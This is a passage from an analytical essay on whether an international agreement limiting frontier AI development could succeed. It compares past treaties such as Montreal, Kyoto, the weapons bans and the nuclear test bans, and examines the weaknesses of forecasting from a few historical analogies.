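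Another possible explanation is that an attempt fails when restraint would require a large sacrifice from a necessary party. This also fits all eight cases. Kyoto looked expensive to the United States, the Baruch Plan would have required large sacrifices from both superpowers, and the other six required less. A limit on frontier AI would require a very large sacrifice, so this explanation predicts that countries would refuse. The eight cases can't show which explanation is right.

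Lieberson argues in *Small N's and big conclusions* that researchers who infer causes from a few cases must assume that causes work without exception, that they have measured everything correctly, that there is only one cause, and that causes don't interact. Sekhon warns in *Quality Meets Quantity* that methods that ignore probability can lead to serious errors.

Treaties fit these assumptions poorly. If Stalin had died earlier, the Baruch Plan might have turned out differently, even with every rating in the table unchanged. Someone drawing up the table in 1978, a year before the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, would probably have recorded the biological weapons ban as kept.

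The features also interact. In a model from *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, G is what a state gains by cheating while the others comply, and v is how much better off it is when everyone complies than when nobody does. Let ψ be the chance that others detect cheating in any period, and δ, as before, the value of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. If detection ends the agreement for good, a state does better to comply as long as

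G / v ≤ ψδ / (1 − δ).

With δ at 0.9, a treaty in which G is half of v holds if inspectors have at least a 6% chance of catching a cheat in each period. If G is five times v, they need a 56% chance. The same inspections could therefore be enough to sustain one treaty but not another, so a rating for verifiability means little unless we also know how tempting it is to cheat.

### Ozone and climate

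A better way to use a few cases is to compare two that are alike in most respects but turned out differently. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare teaching notes (2017), two roommates eat the same meal, except that only one has coleslaw. That roommate falls ill, so a nurse blames the coleslaw. The nurse could be wrong if the roommates also differed in some way that nobody asked about.

Sunstein lists seven similarities between the ozone and climate problems, including long-lived gases emitted by many countries, unfairness between rich and poor, costs that one generation bears for the benefit of another, and the importance of the United States. Yet the US Senate unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol in 1988 and voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining a treaty like Kyoto.

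Orszag and Dinan (2008) point out in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain was much more reluctant than the United States to limit ozone-depleting chemicals but, unlike the United States, actively supported limits on greenhouse gases. A general liking for environmental treaties therefore can't explain what either country did. This supports Sunstein's view that governments respond to what they would gain and lose from a particular treaty.

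According to Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), rich countries had so much to gain from protecting the ozone layer that they could pay poorer ones not to build new CFC industries. The likely victims of climate change, by contrast, are relatively poor, so they can't pay the rich emitters to stop.

But ozone depletion and climate change differ in many other ways. At first, fewer countries mattered for ozone, and a few companies made most of the chemicals that deplete it. Magraw adds that climate science was far more uncertain, that many more activities cause climate change, and that climate change has clearer winners and losers in the short term.

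American politics had changed too. Magraw, a US government official from 1992 to 2001, attributes US policy on Kyoto to a Congress hostile to regulation and an administration close to the oil industry, among other things, rather than to any commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis. In 2001, President Bush reportedly told one of Magraw's staff that he wouldn't sign Kyoto because it "wouldn't be cool".

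The ozone and climate treaties are good evidence that a country can embrace one global treaty and reject another that addresses a similar problem. Comparing them can't show how much of the difference was due to cheap substitutes, the small number of producers or a friendlier Congress. That matters for AI, which has few producers, like ozone-depleting chemicals, but is expensive to restrain, like greenhouse gas emissions. The American exemptions for methyl bromide under the ozone treaty suggest that substitutes mattered a lot.

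### Biological and chemical weapons

In the table, the biological and chemical weapons bans differ only in verifiability and outcome. They are less alike than this suggests, because the ratings leave out other differences, such as new leadership in Moscow and how easily a country could replace a destroyed stockpile.

Fujimoto and Benz see parallels between the verification problems of the biological weapons ban and those of military AI. The comparison supports a fairly modest conclusion, that a treaty without inspections can fail badly. It is weaker evidence about whether adding inspectors to an AI agreement would make it work, because the governments that accepted inspectors for chemical weapons had other reasons to comply.

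### Tests in the air and tests underground

The most closely matched comparison comes from a single negotiation. In the summer of 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground. The governments, the weapons and the general state of relations were the same in both cases, so none of these can explain the difference. The difference can be explained by verification, because only an underground ban needed inspectors.

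Even the partial and complete test bans differed in more than one way. The partial ban still allowed underground tests, so both sides could go on developing weapons, which a complete ban would have restricted much more. Public fear of fallout also gave governments a reason to stop atmospheric tests but not underground ones.

A later treaty, opened for signature in 1996, would ban all nuclear tests and is backed by a worldwide network of monitoring stations. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never taken effect. Some opponents doubted that the network would catch small tests, and others thought the United States might need to test again. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that good verification could prompt an AI agreement, as it has for other kinds of agreement. The test bans support that up to a point, but the Senate wouldn't give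 up the option to test even with much better monitoring.

### The cost of restraint

In two of the three pairs, the agreement that succeeded also required its most important parties to give up less. The four features cover when parties have to give something up, but not how much. The amount probably deserves as much attention as any of the four.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* uses a different method but reaches a similar conclusion. It compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and rates AI as less favourable to cooperation on most of them. Two of the dimensions, substitutes and reputation, strongly affect how much countries give up by holding back. Armies could replace poison gas with conventional weapons, while AI has no close substitute. Using gas also brought disgrace, whereas leading AI development brings prestige.

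The paper calls these ratings the author's own qualitative assessment. Counting them would also exaggerate the case against cooperation on AI, because three of the eight dimensions (strategic value, dual use, and the overlap between military and economic uses) largely describe one fact, that the same AI is valuable to companies and armies.

Forecasters should use evidence from before a treaty was signed to judge how much it required a government to give up. Otherwise, hindsight may lead them to assume that any government that signed gave up little. For example, Nixon gave up biological weapons more than two years before the convention opened for signature, and DuPont had made progress on substitutes before it backed an international limit on CFCs.

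### A weighted estimate, and how easily it moves

Some forecasters would turn the first table into a number by giving more weight to the precedents that most resemble AI. The following scores are only illustrative. A precedent gets 1 point for each feature on which it has the same rating as AI, half a point if its rating is one step away (such as "good" and "mixed"), and nothing if its rating is two steps away.

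| Precedent | Parties | Verifiability | Timing | Chokepoint | Total likeness | Signed and mostly kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Baruch Plan | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Chemical weapons ban | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Missile limits | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Atmospheric test ban | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | Yes |
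| Biological weapons ban | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | No |
| Climate | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | No |

The total likeness is 16, and the successful agreements account for 10 of it, so the weighted success rate is 10 / 16, or 62.5%. Five of the eight precedents succeeded, which is also 62.5%, so all this weighting has made no difference. Other choices do make a difference:

| Change | Weighted success rate |
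|---|---|
| Rate AI's verifiability "good" | 66% |
| Rate AI's verifiability "poor" | 54% |
| Count payoff timing three times | 54% |
| Add the cost of restraint as a fifth feature | 57% |
| Add the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons, with a likeness of 2 | 56% |
| Count only chokepoints | 80% |
| Count only the cost of restraint | 20% |

The rows that include cost assume that the cost of restraint was high in the climate and Baruch cases, moderate for missiles and low in the rest. Small changes move the estimate by less than ten percentage points, but it depends heavily on which factors a forecaster thinks matter. Using the same history, a forecaster who thinks only chokepoints matter gets 80%, and one who thinks only cost matters gets 20%.

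None of these figures is a forecast for AI. The eight precedents are famous mainly because governments signed them, and seven of the eight led to some kind of agreement. Adding more failed negotiations would lower the figures in every row.

A forecaster could also rely on the single closest precedent. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested several ways of using experts' analogies to predict the outcomes of eight real conflicts, such as a strike and a hostile takeover. Using only the analogy each expert rated most similar gave the right answer 46% of the time. Four ways of pooling all the analogies, some weighted by similarity, were right 39 to 40% of the time. With only eight conflicts, that difference may be due to chance.

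The closest-case method gives an absurd result for AI, because ozone and the Baruch Plan tie as the closest cases. The ozone agreement was a great success of environmental diplomacy, and the Baruch Plan failed completely. Changing AI's verifiability rating from "mixed" to "good" makes ozone the closest case and the forecast success, while changing it to "poor" makes the Baruch Plan the closest and the forecast failure.

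Forecasting from similar cases can work well when there is better data. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012), a method based on similar films predicted revenue better than standard regression models did. Film studios have plenty of earlier films to compare. In *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue about forecasting, a character objects to careless uses of Kahneman's work. The character says Kahneman generalised across cases almost as alike as flips of one coin, while others generalise across processes that work in entirely different ways. Treaties are somewhere in between, but they are much less alike than films are.

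### Treaties that share a cause

The weighted estimate also treats the eight precedents as separate pieces of evidence. Six of them concern weapons, and all six depended heavily on Washington and Moscow. The biological weapons ban opened for signature in April 1972, and the two governments signed SALT I the next month, during the same thaw in their relations. In 1987 Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty and accepted inspections of chemical weapons. Several treaties can follow from one improvement in relations between the two governments, and together they are closer to one success than to several.

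Social scientists call a version of this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who objected that societies may share a custom because one copied it from another. Comparative Politics Newsletter (1998) discusses it alongside the problem of few cases. Treaty negotiators also draw on earlier treaties. They designed the chemical weapons ban knowing that the biological weapons ban had no inspectors, and they wrote the Paris Agreement in reaction to the Kyoto Protocol.

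A standard formula gives a sense of how much evidence is lost. If n cases all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they give an average about as reliable as one from

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With six weapons treaties and an invented correlation of 0.5, that is 6 / 3.5, or about 1.7. Counting the missile limits as four separate successes would raise the weighted estimate from 62.5% to 71%, although nobody would have learned anything new.

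A forecaster should usually group treaties by the relationship that produced them. The missile treaties count as one long case of restraint between two particular rivals. They are still valuable because they show how that restraint held up under different leaders and kinds of inspection. But another treaty from the same series would add much less information than a case involving China.

### Possible, likely or well designed

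People use precedents to show that something is possible, to estimate how likely it is, and to work out how to design it. These uses need different evidence:

| Use | Evidence it needs | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that something is possible | One success despite the same supposed obstacle | Missile limits, which show that rivals can restrict their own military power |
| Estimating how likely it is | A fair sample of attempts, including failures | The record above, with the failed talks added |
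| Designing an agreement | Knowledge of why a rule worked or failed | Montreal's rule for tightening limits without a new treaty |

When Aaron Scher, first author of the draft agreement, presented the proposal in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), he cited the nuclear, biological, chemical and ozone treaties to show that countries had done similar things before, but added, "That's not to say it will be easy."

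Scher also argued that cooperation on AI is harder because companies own the technology, not everyone sees it as dangerous, and far more money is at stake. He contrasted a CFC market of around $10 billion at the time of the Montreal Protocol with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. The second figure is 400 times the first, but the size of a market and the value of a company aren't directly comparable, and Scher put the difference between the industries at only about 30-fold.

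One of the differences he lists could instead make cooperation on AI easier. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would also destroy the country that built it. If governments believed this, they would have less reason to cheat on an AI treaty than they had with missile treaties.

The draft also borrows rules from past treaties. Scher and colleagues note that many arms control agreements forbid countries to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of monitoring, and their draft has a similar rule. The draft also includes challenge inspections, the short-notice searches that the chemical weapons ban allows. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), no country had ever used them. The chemical weapons ban therefore shows that governments will sign such a clause, but it is much weaker evidence about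 whether they would be willing to use it.

Popular arguments often treat proof that agreement is possible as evidence that it is likely. "Nuclear rivals signed limits, so AI rivals can" is sound if it means only that rivalry doesn't make agreement impossible. It is weak evidence that agreement is likely, because it leaves out the talks that failed. Greminger comes close to the weaker argument when he suggests that a shared sense of danger may be enough to make the two sides negotiate.

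Concluding that AI diplomacy will fail because climate diplomacy did is the opposite mistake. One disappointing family of treaties shows that countries can fail even when they agree about the danger, but not how often they do. Supporters of the ozone treaty sometimes also use it as a model for an AI treaty and assume that copying its trade restrictions would reproduce its success, but those restrictions would do little to bring in China, a necessary party.

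Experts on treaty design can also give a misleading impression of how likely a treaty is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* says that the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes offer the strongest precedents for AI agreements with binding commitments and inspections. That may be right, but those regimes could still be poor guides to whether the United States and China would agree to anything similar.

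### Is AI too different to compare?

Some critics think AI is too unlike past technologies for these comparisons to be very useful. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that AI differs from nuclear weapons more than it resembles them. Nuclear power stations can run without making bomb material, but peaceful AI can't be separated from harmful AI in the same way, since a system that helps chemists find medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Private companies also dominate the field. They built 51 notable models in 2023, while governments built two. Once a developer releases a model openly, nobody can do much to stop it from spreading.

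Klyman and Piliero's chart lists ten similarities and ten differences, so their case depends on the differences being more important, which is true for some purposes. But copying and open release matter less for a limit on training new models, and they accept that governments can control the computing power that training needs. They estimate that the United States and China control more than two thirds of that computing power.

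They still recommend learning from agreements about behaviour, such as the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which restrained how American and Soviet ships and aircraft acted near each other. They suggest adapting its system of advance notice so that countries announce large training runs. Another model is the Outer Space Treaty, which makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. They also cite the 2015 promise by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property by hacking, a less encouraging precedent because American officials accused China of breaking it about three years later.

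If AI were too different for any comparison, that would be no more reason for pessimism than for optimism. Forecasters would have less evidence, so they should be less confident of either success or failure.

Hatz answers the critics with a review of 43 studies that apply nuclear history to AI. Many of the studies use that history in ways that don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. Some borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction into a theory about sabotaging AI projects. Others draw warnings from failures such as the Baruch Plan, or use its boldness to show that governments have seriously considered radical ideas. Hatz argues that differences can be informative too. If a policy worked for uranium but would fail for software, finding out why helps people design a better one.

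Comparisons with past treaties give people designing an AI agreement useful concepts, warnings and a wider range of options. For example, comparing chips with uranium shows that an AI agreement also has to protect trained models. But these comparisons are little help in estimating the chance that countries will sign.

The way Hatz chose the studies also favours a positive answer. The review includes only work that uses the nuclear case to make recommendations for AI, so it leaves out people who considered the comparison and decided it wasn't useful. The review shows that researchers have found many uses for nuclear history, but not that their recommendations are right.

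### Choosing a class to suit the answer

Scher responds to the claim that no one could ban AI research by saying, "Perhaps we need to change the reference class." He would compare it with work on biological weapons and with nuclear information, which American law can treat as secret from the moment it exists. This is a fair argument that a ban is possible. But governments restrict those fields because they already think them dangerous, and people disagree mainly about whether AI research belongs with them. Someone who compared AI research with ordinary software could just as easily conclude that no one could ban it.

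Green and Armstrong suspect that people often look for an analogy that supports their forecast and then stop. They give the example of American officials who approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, and relied only on the British port of Milford Haven, which they thought was the most comparable site. Critics objected that Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to prove that it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground there and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil.

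In Green and Armstrong's test, experts who used unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, barely better than the 28% expected by chance. Other experts had to list analogies to the new conflict, rate how similar each was, and match each analogy's outcome to a possible outcome of the conflict. A fixed rule then turned their answers into forecasts, which were right 46% of the time. Experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, though that figure rests on only 23 forecasts.

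The fixed rule was useful because experts sometimes ignored their own evidence. In 22 cases they made a forecast that contradicted their analogies, and only 25% of those forecasts were right, while the rule would have got 45% right. In a study of private-equity investments, Lovallo and colleagues found that a reference class worked better than a few analogies familiar to the person deciding.

The following procedure applies these findings to treaties:

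1. Write down the exact outcome and date. "The United States and China sign a limit on training runs by 2030" is a different forecast from "an AI treaty succeeds".
2. Ask people who disagree about AI to list precedents, and include negotiations that collapsed. Nobody should remove a case after seeing which way it points.
3. For each case, name the cause of the outcome and the evidence for it, then rate AI on that cause. Group cases that share the same governments and period.
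4. Choose the rule for combining the cases before working out the answer.
5. Change one rating, one case and the importance of one feature, and publish the whole range of results.

This won't stop a determined person from getting the answer they want, because anyone who knows the history can guess how most choices will affect the result. Green and Armstrong reduced a similar problem by disguising the conflicts in their study so that the experts wouldn't recognise them. A forecaster could do the same for AI by asking historians of arms control about an unnamed technology that two rivals want, that a few suppliers make possible and that inspectors can only partly monitor.
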